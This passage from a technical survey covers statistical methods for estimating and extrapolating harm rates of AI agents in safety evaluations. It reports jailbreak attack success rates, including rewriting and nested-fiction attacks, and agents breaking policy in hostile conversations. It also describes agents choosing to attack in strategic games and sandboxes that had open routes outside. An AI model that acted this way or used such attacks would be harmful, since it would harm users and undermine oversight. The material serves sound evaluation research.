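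This bet is one half of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which can also stop in favour of the other hypothesis. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used Wald's test to detect when a change makes an agent worse at its tasks. In experiments with five models, three scenarios and 7,605 trials, the test needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. Those experiments measured pass rates on ordinary tasks, and the possible saving is smaller for rare harms. If the true harm rate is 0.2%, the bet on 0.2% passes the agent after about 620 episodes on average. A fixed-size test with a 90% chance of passing the same agent needs about 770, so the bet needs roughly a fifth fewer.

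Other evaluations have used the same family of methods. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), Richter, He and colleagues used hundreds of prompts to detect changes in how toxic a model's answers were. *CELEUS* (2026), which estimates a model's average score from part of a fixed set of questions, reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer questions than the methods it was compared with.

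### Confidence sequences and their cost

An evaluator often wants a range of plausible harm rates instead of a verdict on one threshold. An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the true rate in 95% of evaluations if the analyst calculates it once, at a planned moment. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each episode, that all cover the true rate at the same time with probability 95%:

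P(the true rate is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs confidence sequences that narrow towards zero width under weak assumptions about the data. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas and others, 2022) connects them to betting. A gambler bets against every possible harm rate at once, and the interval contains the rates against which the stake has never reached 20.

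The price is width. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple sequence that spreads the permitted error δ over all sample sizes. After n observations, its margin on each side of the estimate is

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. The same kind of interval has a margin of 4.3 points if the results are checked only once, at a planned point, and the sequence would need about 5,800 episodes to match that. Both margins are too wide to be useful for a harm rate near 1%, because the formula doesn't account for the lower variance of rare events.

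Betting on the outcomes directly does much better. Suppose the gambler spreads the initial stake evenly over all harm rates from 0% to 100%, and the evaluation finds 10 harms in 1,000 episodes. The confidence sequence then gives 0.2% to 2.8%, compared with 0.5% to 1.8% for an exact interval at a single planned look. The interval is nearly twice as wide, but it stays valid whenever the evaluator looks. Concentrating the bet on low rates would narrow it, provided the evaluator chooses the bet in advance.

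An anytime-valid stopping rule may need more samples than a small budget allows. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) asks an agent the same question repeatedly and tries to stop once the agent's most common answer is certain. Its anytime-valid rule needs 53 samples even if the agent always gives the same answer. The budget was 20, so the rule never stopped sampling early. In contrast, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) determined whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most models were far from the top three, so a wide confidence interval was enough to rule them out.

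### Red-teaming that stops at the first success

*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Red-teamers usually try many prompts for each harmful goal, revise them in response to the model's answers and stop at the first success. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which any attempt worked. Stopping at the first success doesn't bias this share, but the share depends heavily on how many attempts were allowed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of independent attempts, and so succeeds at least once within 90 attempts about 60% of the time.

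Their experiments show how this can change which attack looks strongest. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 harmful requests, and one that wraps the request in nested fiction succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fiction attack only one. When each could generate at most five, the rewriting attack fell 50 percentage points behind. The change also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

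Repeating a request can produce harmful responses even without an attack. Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 requests when asked once in plain words. When Nguyen and colleagues made each request 100 times, their stricter grader judged at least one response harmful for half of the requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success on one attempt and success on the best of many are different estimands. They liken comparing the two to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Converting one figure into the other is unreliable when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose each goal is attempted until it succeeds or reaches 90 attempts, and that half of the goals succeed on 10% of attempts while the other half never do. The easy goals take about ten attempts each and the impossible ones take all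 90, so only 1% of all attempts succeed, although the true success rate on a first attempt is 5%. An analyst who put the 1% into a formula that assumes equally difficult goals would predict success on 60% of goals within 90 attempts, when the actual share is 50%. A table showing the share of goals achieved by each attempt number avoids the conversion and can be compiled directly from the logs.

The stopping rule also depends on the grader. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a search that stops at the first response marked harmful will appear to succeed on about 60% of goals within 90 attempts, even against a model that never misbehaves. Because searches select for the grader's mistakes, someone should check the response that ended each search.

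An adaptive search looks for weak points, so its success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter harm. The search can still support other conclusions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to test the claim that a system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor can choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

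The researchers applied this method to a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the required minimum was 83%. The adaptive auditor wasn't told the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. It detected the failure with fewer cases than every fixed-plan auditor except one that already knew where the weaknesses were. In a separate experiment with planted faults, an auditor that knew their location needed only 15 to 25 cases.

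Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because the auditor may have searched badly. In the same experiments, auditors with poor search strategies often passed systems that had planted faults. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore require the auditor to set a search budget in advance. They prove that no anytime-valid test can pass a sound system before this budget runs out more often than the test's permitted error rate. A red team can stop once it has enough evidence of harm, but it has to finish the planned search before counting the absence of harm in the agent's favour.

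## Predicting harm beyond the observed limit

All the methods so far estimate harm over observed steps. Developers often need to predict harm beyond that range, such as whether an agent that looks safe over 15 steps will still be safe over 100. The answer depends on an assumption about the unobserved steps, and plausible assumptions can give very different predictions.

### Why short runs cannot settle the question

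Suppose one agent has a 0.05% hazard of harm at every step. A second has the same hazard for the first 20 steps and a 1% hazard afterwards, perhaps because its context has filled up and it has lost track of its instructions. Neither agent finishes its task or crashes. By step 100, the first agent will have done harm in 4.9% of episodes and the second in 55.7%.

The two agents behave identically in a 15-step evaluation, so any method of analysis will tend to give the same prediction for both, however many episodes the evaluator runs. That prediction must be wrong for at least one of them. An analyst who assumes a constant hazard will predict 4.9% for both.

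The gap can be written as one unknown number. If K is the limit and L is the longer length of interest, then

F(L) = F(K) + R(K) × G

where G is the probability that an episode still running without harm after step K goes on to do harm by step L. The logs give good estimates of F(K) and R(K) but contain no information about G. As with the ceiling on the harm rate, the uncertainty is largest when many episodes are still running at the limit. In an evaluation with completions, G also depends on how soon the remaining episodes would finish, so the analyst needs an assumption about the hazard of completion as well.

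### Constant and Weibull hazards

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, h. If nothing else ends the episodes, the probability of harm by step L is 1 − (1 − h)ᴸ.

The usual next choice is the Weibull model, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the probability of getting past step t without harm, s sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. If k is 2, for example, the hazard at step 100 is about ten times the hazard at step 10.

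Small changes in k matter a great deal over long distances. Suppose 5% of episodes include a harm by step 15.

| Shape, k | Predicted harm by step 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling) | 15% |
| 1 (constant) | 29% |
| 1.5 (rising) | 59% |

An analyst can estimate k from the times of the observed harms, but not very precisely. If the 5% comes from 50 harms in 1,000 episodes and the best estimate of k is 1, the 95% interval for k runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. The prediction for step 100 then ranges from 18% to 44%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 5% itself. This range assumes the Weibull model is right. For the agent whose hazard jumps at step 20, the model would miss the jump completely, because the agent's first 15 steps fit k = 1 perfectly.

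### A mixture of safe and dangerous tasks

Extrapolation can also predict far too much harm. Suppose half of an evaluation's tasks have a 0.1% hazard at every step and the other half have a 5% hazard. By step 15, harm has occurred in 27.6% of episodes. A constant hazard of 2.1% per step would produce the same figure, but would predict harm in 88% of episodes by step 100, when the true figure is 54%.

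The prediction is too high because few episodes of the dangerous tasks stay free of harm for long. By step 100, harm has occurred in nearly all of them, but in only about 10% of the episodes of the safe tasks. This heterogeneity between tasks makes the average hazard among the episodes still at risk fall from 2.6% at step 1 to 1.7% at step 15 and 0.13% at step 100, although no task becomes safer as it goes on.

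A Weibull curve captures some of this decline. The curve through the true harm rates at steps 5 and 15 has k = 0.88 and predicts 82% by step 100. This is closer but still much too high, because the first 15 steps contain only the start of the decline.

A game experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that predictions from a constant hazard can be badly wrong for real models. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. When the agents did not know how long the game would last, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack, almost always in the first period. A constant hazard estimated from that period would predict an attack in nearly every game by period 10. But the games that got past the first period nearly always stayed peaceful until the end. The 80 games pooled four models that differed greatly in how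 readily they attacked.

### From half-lives to declining hazards

The same confusion between time and mixture appears in a debate about why AI agents fail at long tasks, in which researchers measure a task's length by how long a human would need to do it.

Ord proposed in 2025 that each agent has a half-life. If the agent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human one hour, it should succeed at a quarter of the two-hour tasks and an eighth of the three-hour ones. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these lengths as 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

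A constant hazard would also suggest a simple explanation, that a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. Human results fitted the model less well. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded at more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability. He warned in a footnote that tasks of differing difficulty could affect AI agents' curves in the same way.

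In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao's summary, the estimated shape parameter k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against a constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks.

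| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on very short ones. The choice of curve matters even more for very high reliability. Ord noted that the task length for 99% success is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull model as under the log-logistic curve that METR uses. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but the data cannot show which is right at 99% success. An evaluator who needs to keep harm below 1% would face the same difficulty.

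### Why a declining curve does not show a declining hazard

In November 2026, Zhao showed how little a curve across tasks can reveal about what happens within one. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the length at which the agent succeeds half of the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose each task has a Weibull hazard with the same k, multiplied by a factor for that task's difficulty. Zhao proved that some distribution of difficulty will reproduce METR's curve exactly for any k equal to or greater than β.

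With β = 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise in proportion to time (k = 2). All three produce the same curve, so collecting more tasks would not distinguish them. A rising hazard can fit this curve because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy ones, which can outweigh the rise. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but very different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53. Fitted values of about 0.6 are therefore not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

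### What repeated runs add

Running each task several times can distinguish between the two explanations. In the earlier mixture of safe and dangerous tasks, 72.4% of runs cause no harm in 15 steps. If all tasks were equally dangerous, two runs of the same task would both be harmless 52.4% of the time. The actual figure is 59.3%, because harmless runs are concentrated in the safe tasks.

That 59.3% is also the share of single runs that would get through 30 steps without harm, because when a task's hazard is constant, two 15-step runs carry the same total risk as one 30-step run. In the same way, we can predict the result at 105 steps from seven 15-step runs of each task. All seven are harmless 45.2% of the time, which implies harm in 54.8% of 105-step runs, the exact figure for the mixture.

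Zhao's general formula for success at tasks is

Pr(two runs of length t both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With a constant hazard, the probability that two runs of a task both succeed equals the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. With k = 2, it equals the single-run probability at only 1.41 times the length, because a rising hazard makes one long run riskier than two short ones. An analyst can therefore estimate k by finding the task length at which the single-run success rate matches the two-run rate. This method assumes that runs of a task are independent given its difficulty, and that the distribution of difficulty does not change with task length.

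Repeated runs still cannot reveal a change that comes after the last observed step. For the agent whose hazard jumps at step 20, someone using seven 15-step runs of each task would predict harm in 5.1% of 105-step runs, while the true figure is 57.9%.

Zhao applied the formula to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model. For some of the strongest models, the hazard appeared to rise. Zhao then compared runs from different batches, to avoid counting runs that shared a temporary fault. These estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older release, and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs in the newer release and kept only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten of its strongest models.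 The result therefore depends on which runs and tasks are included, as well as on another assumption.

### Whether long tasks begin like short ones

To interpret k as a change in hazard within a task, the analyst has to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success rates fall faster with length, and the analyst can infer a rising hazard where none exists. The analyst usually cannot detect this problem from data that record only whether each task succeeded.

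An evaluation needs this assumption if it uses short tasks to predict behaviour on long ones. If it instead cuts off long tasks after 15 steps, it can describe those steps without the assumption, because it observes the real beginning of each task.

Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs of every problem at each length. Each problem consisted of a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from the longer request. One experiment used a second model with lengths of 48 and 96.

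| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Accuracy lost on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
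| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication with recommended settings, most of the loss came near step 24. The error rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

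The third experiment varied the length of the lists separately from the number of steps requested. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for 11.5 points, more than the 9.5-point total loss, because an added instruction seemed to help slightly. The extra lists came to only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost. Asking for more steps accounted for another 11.4, although this comparison also removed a sentence from the prompt.

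In the same experiments, errors came faster in the second half of a run for at least some problems. If a problem's hazard were constant, the chance of getting every step right would be the square of the chance of getting the first half right. In the 48-step runs with Qwen3-8B, it was lower than that square by between 49.5 and 63.2 percentage points on average. In gpt-oss-20b's 96-step runs, the shortfall was 13.2 points.

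When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct number at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level of the first 24 steps, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. The improvement could come from the shorter lists or from removing the model's earlier reasoning.

The experiments used arithmetic chains rather than agent tasks, and both models are small by the standards of late 2026. The results show that the prefix assumption can fail and that a hazard can rise within a run, but not how often either happens when an agent works in a mailbox or a code repository.

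### Task failure and harm

None of this evidence measures harm. As with crashes, struggling can make an agent more or less dangerous, so the hazards of failure and harm may move in opposite directions. An agent also needs an opportunity to cause harm, such as the final booking screen in *SEAM*, so the hazard of harm may be zero for many steps and then jump.

A run can also go wrong well before any visible damage. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) identified the decisive step in 47 failed runs. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. About 81% of the decisive steps were reads, and 6% were edits. When the researchers rechecked ten runs with a larger budget, the decisive step sometimes moved later, so the limited budget explains part of the pattern.

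If harm works in a similar way, a short test could end after the agent has misunderstood its task but before it has acted on the mistake. The harm hazard would then look low just before it rises. But the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how the hazard of going wrong changes over a typical run.

The turn-budget results from *BLINDSPOT* allow a rough check of predictions about harm itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the policy in 24% of hostile conversations within four turns. A constant hazard would give 42% within eight turns, but the measured rate was 33%. For Mistral Large 3, the predicted rate was 58% and the measured rate was 47%. Both measured rates were lower than predicted, as they would be with a mixture of easy and hard targets. Conversations that ended early could have the same effect, and a persistent simulated user is a special case.

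An evaluator predicting harm beyond the limit should give a range based on several hazard curves, including one that rises, because a good fit over the observed steps is not enough to justify using a single curve.

### Agents that know their limit

So far, the hazard has depended on how many steps have passed, but an agent that knows its limit may also respond to how many remain. Bouke points out that the estimates up to the limit are still valid, because they describe how the agent behaved under that limit. But they do not apply under a different limit, and neither does Bouke's formula for the largest acceptable limit.

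Suppose an agent rushes to finish as it nears the step limit, so its per-step hazard rises from 0.2% to 3% for the last five steps. It does harm in 15.8% of episodes under a 15-step limit and 29.0% under a 100-step limit. Fitting a constant hazard to the 15-step result would give an estimate of 68% for the 100-step limit. The 100-step runs are also a poor guide to the 15-step limit, because only 3.0% of them would show harm in their first 15 steps.

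Chupilkin's game comes closest to testing how harm differs between hidden and disclosed limits. Every game could last at most ten periods, but Chupilkin told only some agents this. The share of games that ended in an attack was 65% when the limit was hidden and 100% when it was disclosed. Attacks also came later when agents knew the limit, after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods instead of 0.02. The agents' written reasoning included the standard argument for attacking in such games, that nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last period, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. A test with a hidden limit would therefore have underestimated how often agents attack when the end is announced.

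A model with 32 billion parameters in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) responded more crudely, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to cooperation when the game had no fixed end. It seemed to react to the kind of game rather than the number of rounds left. Smaller models behaved the same in both versions. Disclosing a limit may therefore change the hazard throughout the run, only near its end, or not at all.

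A known limit can also change when an agent stops, and therefore how long it is exposed to a possible harm. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents recognized the results as useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. When the prompt stated a budget of eight actions and showed a countdown, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters usually waited until the last action to answer. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and they made about twice as many tool calls without being more successful. If each call carried some risk of harm, doubling the limit would nearly double the total risk.

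When the software forced an answer after five useless results in a row, the stopping point stayed the same. In that set-up, the hazard of stopping depended on what the agent had found, so an estimate made at one limit would apply much better to the other.

Telling the model its token limit made little difference in the most carefully controlled study. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding model on 136 repair tasks with a limit that allowed about two attempts. The prompt stated the limit in some runs and contained an unrelated sentence of similar length in others.

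| Prompt under the same token limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 53.5% |
| Unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Statement of the limit | 57.9% |

Stating the limit lowered success by 2.8 percentage points compared with the unrelated sentence, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. Under a tighter limit of about one attempt, the loss was 4.2 points. A comparison with no added sentence would have shown a gain of 4.4 points and wrongly suggested that knowing the limit helped. Evaluators testing whether disclosure changes harm should likewise use a neutral sentence as the control.

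With only one or two attempts, these agents had little opportunity to pace themselves. They may also have been unable to track their own token use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability by replaying completed runs and asking the agent at each turn how much more it would need to finish. All five models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it, in all four test environments. On runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

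Although *BAGEN* did not test whether knowing a budget changes behaviour, its results suggest that agents may respond less to a token limit than to a step limit, because they can count steps but have to guess at tokens. A countdown removes the need to guess. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents that were told the total time at the start did better when they also saw the time remaining at every turn. Evaluators should therefore report both whether the agent knew the limit and whether it saw a countdown.

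### Evaluation lengths and real sessions

The longer people let an agent work, the further an evaluator needs to extrapolate. Many safety evaluations are short. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* normally stops after four turns, OS-BLIND after 15 or 20 steps and *SEAM* after 40. Tests of ability can run longer. Lin and colleagues allowed 160 turns on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software problems.

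Session length also depends on the agent. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 used 12 turns on average and Qwen3-235B used 63. A 40-turn limit would cover most of Claude's work but cut off much of Qwen's. A developer should therefore compare the evaluation limit with session lengths for the same model, measured in the same unit.

The average or typical session is a poor basis for that comparison because a few long sessions may account for most of the harm. Suppose 90% of an agent's sessions last 10 steps and 10% last 200, and its hazard is 0.05% per step for the first 20 steps and 1% per step afterwards. Harm occurs in 0.5% of the short sessions, 84% of the long ones and 8.8% of all sessions, and about 95% of the harmful sessions are long. A 15-step evaluation would cover 90% of sessions completely but yield a harm rate of 0.5%.

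## Designing and reporting evaluations so that harm rates can be corrected

Most of the corrections so far depend on details such as how each episode ended, at which step, and whether the agent knew its limit. Two audits in 2026 found that evaluators seldom publish these details. An evaluator who plans ahead can record them and set limits that keep the later analysis simple.

### Two audits of published evaluations

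Bouke examined whether each of 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 recorded enough data to estimate the hazards of completion, safe stopping and scope escape.

| Finding | Evaluations (of 102) |
|---|---|
| Did not say whether the agent knew its limit | 90 |
| Did not separate an exhausted limit from failure | 79 |
| Did not separate blocked attempts from successful ones | 79 |
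| Had no code for safe stopping | 58 |
| Released step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |

Besides the 17 different units noted earlier, the audit found 53 evaluations that either counted only whole runs or stated no limit in the unit they used. None of the 26 evaluations that released step-by-step records had everything the full model needs. The closest was a study of reasoning effort with 840 runs. It fixed its unit and limits and recorded both blocked and successful attempts, but it had no label for an agent that stopped safely.

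These counts are approximate. A second coder re-answered the questions for 30 evaluations without seeing the original answers. The two coders agreed only half of the time on the unit and on whether step-by-step records were available, and 73% to 77% of the time on whether an evaluation separated exhausted limits or blocked attempts. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original material, and the final answer differed from the first coder's in 108 of 550 cases. The answers for the other 52 evaluations come from a single reading. Bouke also counted a distinction as absent if a paper did not mention it, so some of the 79 may have kept separate codes without reporting them. Including partial and unclear cases would raise the 79 to 90.

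Bouke acknowledges that the questions favour the data Bouke's own model requires, but replies that they were fixed in advance and that a script turned the answers into verdicts. This addresses arbitrary coding but not the choice of questions. An evaluation can fail the audit and still report a sound harm rate for its own limit, because that rate requires only the number of harms and the number of episodes. The separate record of blocked attempts is mainly useful for separating the agent's disposition from the environment, as Bouke does. But any survival analysis requires a stated unit, and calculating the ceiling on the harm rate requires a count of the episodes that reached the limit.

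Masters and colleagues looked at software instead of papers. None of the 50 repositories they inspected in April 2026, which included test frameworks, benchmarks and training systems, reported failed runs beside the headline score, as noted earlier. Eleven absorbed failures into the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and nine logged them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because two parts of one repository handled failures differently.)

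One example from Masters and colleagues compares two coding agents built on the same version of GPT-4o. Out of 500 repair tasks, one agent submitted no solution for 50 and the other for four. The agents' scores differed by 15.6 percentage points when missing solutions were counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were left out. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover several categories, so the audit does not estimate how common the problem is across all agent research. Most of the repositories measure ability or train models. In a harm evaluation, treating failed runs as ordinary results would usually mean counting them as safe.

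One paper proposes that each published score come with the full record of its runs and a *drops manifest*, a list of the runs and data fields that the score left out. Full records can also reveal harm that the score missed. The paper's reanalysis of published data from GAP, a benchmark for agents that use tools, found forbidden tool calls in 1,002 of 4,855 cases that the benchmark had classed as safe based on the agent's written reply.

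*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and proposes eight items that every benchmark should report. These include 95% confidence intervals and the rate at which agents refuse harmless tasks, but not the step limit or the number of episodes that reached it. The paper also found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measured only safety. Without a completion rate, readers can't tell a careful agent from one that ran out of steps.

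### What Inspect records when a run stops

Much of the necessary information is already in the logs. Inspect, for example, handles each kind of interruption differently.

| What happens | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| The episode reaches a limit | Inspect ends it and scores what the agent has done so far |
| The software raises an error | The whole evaluation fails; if the evaluator tolerates errors, the episode stays unscored |
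| The model provider's filter blocks a reply | The episode continues and receives a score |
| The grading model gives an unreadable verdict | The episode stays unscored |
| A helper agent used as a tool reaches its own limit | The main agent receives a message and continues |
| The evaluation process crashes | Unfinished episodes become cancelled errors, and a retry runs them again |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* explains that averages leave out unscored results, and the status of the whole log does not show how many there were. UK AISI describes an option that marks a few repeatedly hanging episodes as terminated by the operator, after which the log can finish with the status "success". The analyst therefore needs to check each episode for errors. Inspect also keeps the original errors of any episode it retried, so the analyst can compare first attempts with retries.

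Inspect has two kinds of time limit. The ordinary limit counts all elapsed time, while the *working limit* excludes time spent waiting, such as for a busy model provider or for a monitor to approve an action. The choice matters when an evaluator compares an agent with and without a monitor. If each step takes one minute and the monitor takes another minute to approve it, an ordinary limit of 30 minutes gives the agent 30 steps without the monitor but only 15 with it. For the example agent, this would lower the harm rate from 15.7% to 10.7% even if the monitor never blocked anything. A working limit or a turn limit avoids this problem. However, UK AISI warns that working time can be undercounted and recommends always setting an ordinary time limit as well. In that case, the ordinary limit should be generous.

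Token limits can cover all tokens, only those the model generates, or a weighted mixture. Inspect's log stores the number of turns in each episode and, if there was a token limit, its type and how much of it the agent used. It doesn't mark the first harm unless the evaluator writes a scorer that does so.

The same settings can also end episodes differently in different versions of Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog*, the version released on 31 October 2026 fixed a fault with certain agents that run inside the test environment. When such an agent reaches its own limit, Inspect now ends only that agent, not the whole episode. Evaluators should therefore report the version number along with the limits.

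### Designs and what they cost

The simplest design gives every agent the same limit, in the same unit, and makes it long enough that few episodes reach it. Only episodes that would have been cut off at a shorter limit use the extra steps, so the average episode grows proportionally less than the limit. Raising the example agent's limit from 15 to 50 steps would lengthen the average episode by 72%, from 10.7 to 18.5 steps, and reduce the share still running at the limit from 46% to 8%.

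If that is too expensive, the evaluator can give the longer limit to a random subset.

| Design for 1,000 episodes | Steps used | Standard error of the harm rate at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All stop at step 15 | 10,700 | No estimate |
| A random 200 continue to step 50 | 12,300 | About 2 points |
| All continue to step 50 | 18,500 | 1.2 points |

In the middle design, about 107 of the 1,000 episodes do harm by step 15. Of the 200 episodes selected for the longer limit, about 93 are still running at that point, and an average of about 15.5 of those do harm later. Since only one episode in five had the longer limit, each late harm counts five times, and the estimate is (107 + 5 × 15.5)/1,000, or 18.5%. Using only the 200 longer episodes would raise the standard error to 2.7 points, because it would ignore data from the other 800 on the first 15 steps.

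Randomly assigning episodes to several limits gives the same kind of estimate and tests whether agents adapt to the limit. If they don't, groups with different limits should have the same harm rate over the steps they share. Estimates are less precise at late steps because few episodes reach them. The software should draw each limit before the episode begins, hide it from the agent and log the probability of drawing it. Evaluators who extend runs because they look interesting create informative censoring.

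Letting an agent continue after its first harm takes extra steps and requires a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything real. Isolation can fail, and in 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the outside. Keeping the environment running after the agent completes its task can reveal delayed damage. But asking the agent to carry on gives it a new task, so its behaviour there does not show what it would have done if the old task had lasted longer.

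Benign twin tasks, as in *SEAM*, measure how often an agent gets far enough to do harm. Giving every task a twin doubles the number of runs, and someone has to write and check each pair. Writing twins for only a random sample of tasks takes fewer runs and less work, and still gives an unbiased estimate of the average completion rate.

Repeated runs of each task help to separate a changing hazard from a mixture of safe and dangerous tasks, but they add less precision than new tasks do. With the earlier correlation of 0.2 between repeats, two runs of each of 500 tasks give the same precision as about 833 independent episodes, compared with 208 for 20 runs of each of 50 tasks. The 500-task design still lets evaluators compare single runs with pairs, but it requires writing 450 more tasks.

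### Allocating a sampling budget at random

Random limits are most useful when the evaluator can do long runs for only some cases. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* gives an algorithm for this situation, but it counts repeated responses to the same prompt rather than steps by an agent. The algorithm is meant to give each new prompt a number L such that, for 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than response L.

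1. On a separate set of training prompts, fit a model that predicts q(τ), the number of responses by which an unsafe one will have appeared with probability τ.
2. For each prompt in a second set, the calibration prompts, calculate q at a fairly high level, such as τ = 20%, and cap it at a maximum, M. Call the result f.
3. For each calibration prompt, draw at random whether to test it. With probability π, sample up to f responses, and otherwise sample none.
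4. For each level τ, estimate how often an unsafe response comes before q(τ). Count only the tested prompts, and give each a weight of 1/π.
5. Choose the largest τ for which this estimate is at most 10%, provided it is also at most 10% at every lower level. For a new prompt, L is the predicted q(τ).

Censoring does no damage here because the evaluator chose every π and so, unlike with crashes, knows every weight exactly.

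The algorithm chooses the probabilities that minimize the average weight within the budget, because large weights make the estimate noisy. It sets π in proportion to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose 1,000 prompts need 100 responses each, another 1,000 need 400 each, and the budget is 150,000 responses. The best probabilities are 50% and 25%, which give weights of 2 and 4 and an average of 3. Testing every prompt with a probability of 30% would use the same budget but give an average weight of 3.33.

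On average, the random draw would select 500 of the shorter prompts and 250 of the longer ones. If 40 of the selected shorter prompts and 20 of the selected longer ones produced an unsafe response before q(τ), the weighted count would be 40 × 2 + 20 × 4 = 160. Dividing by 2,000 gives an estimated error rate of 8%, so this level would be acceptable.

The method's guarantee allows for some shortfall. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts that the bound covers is at least

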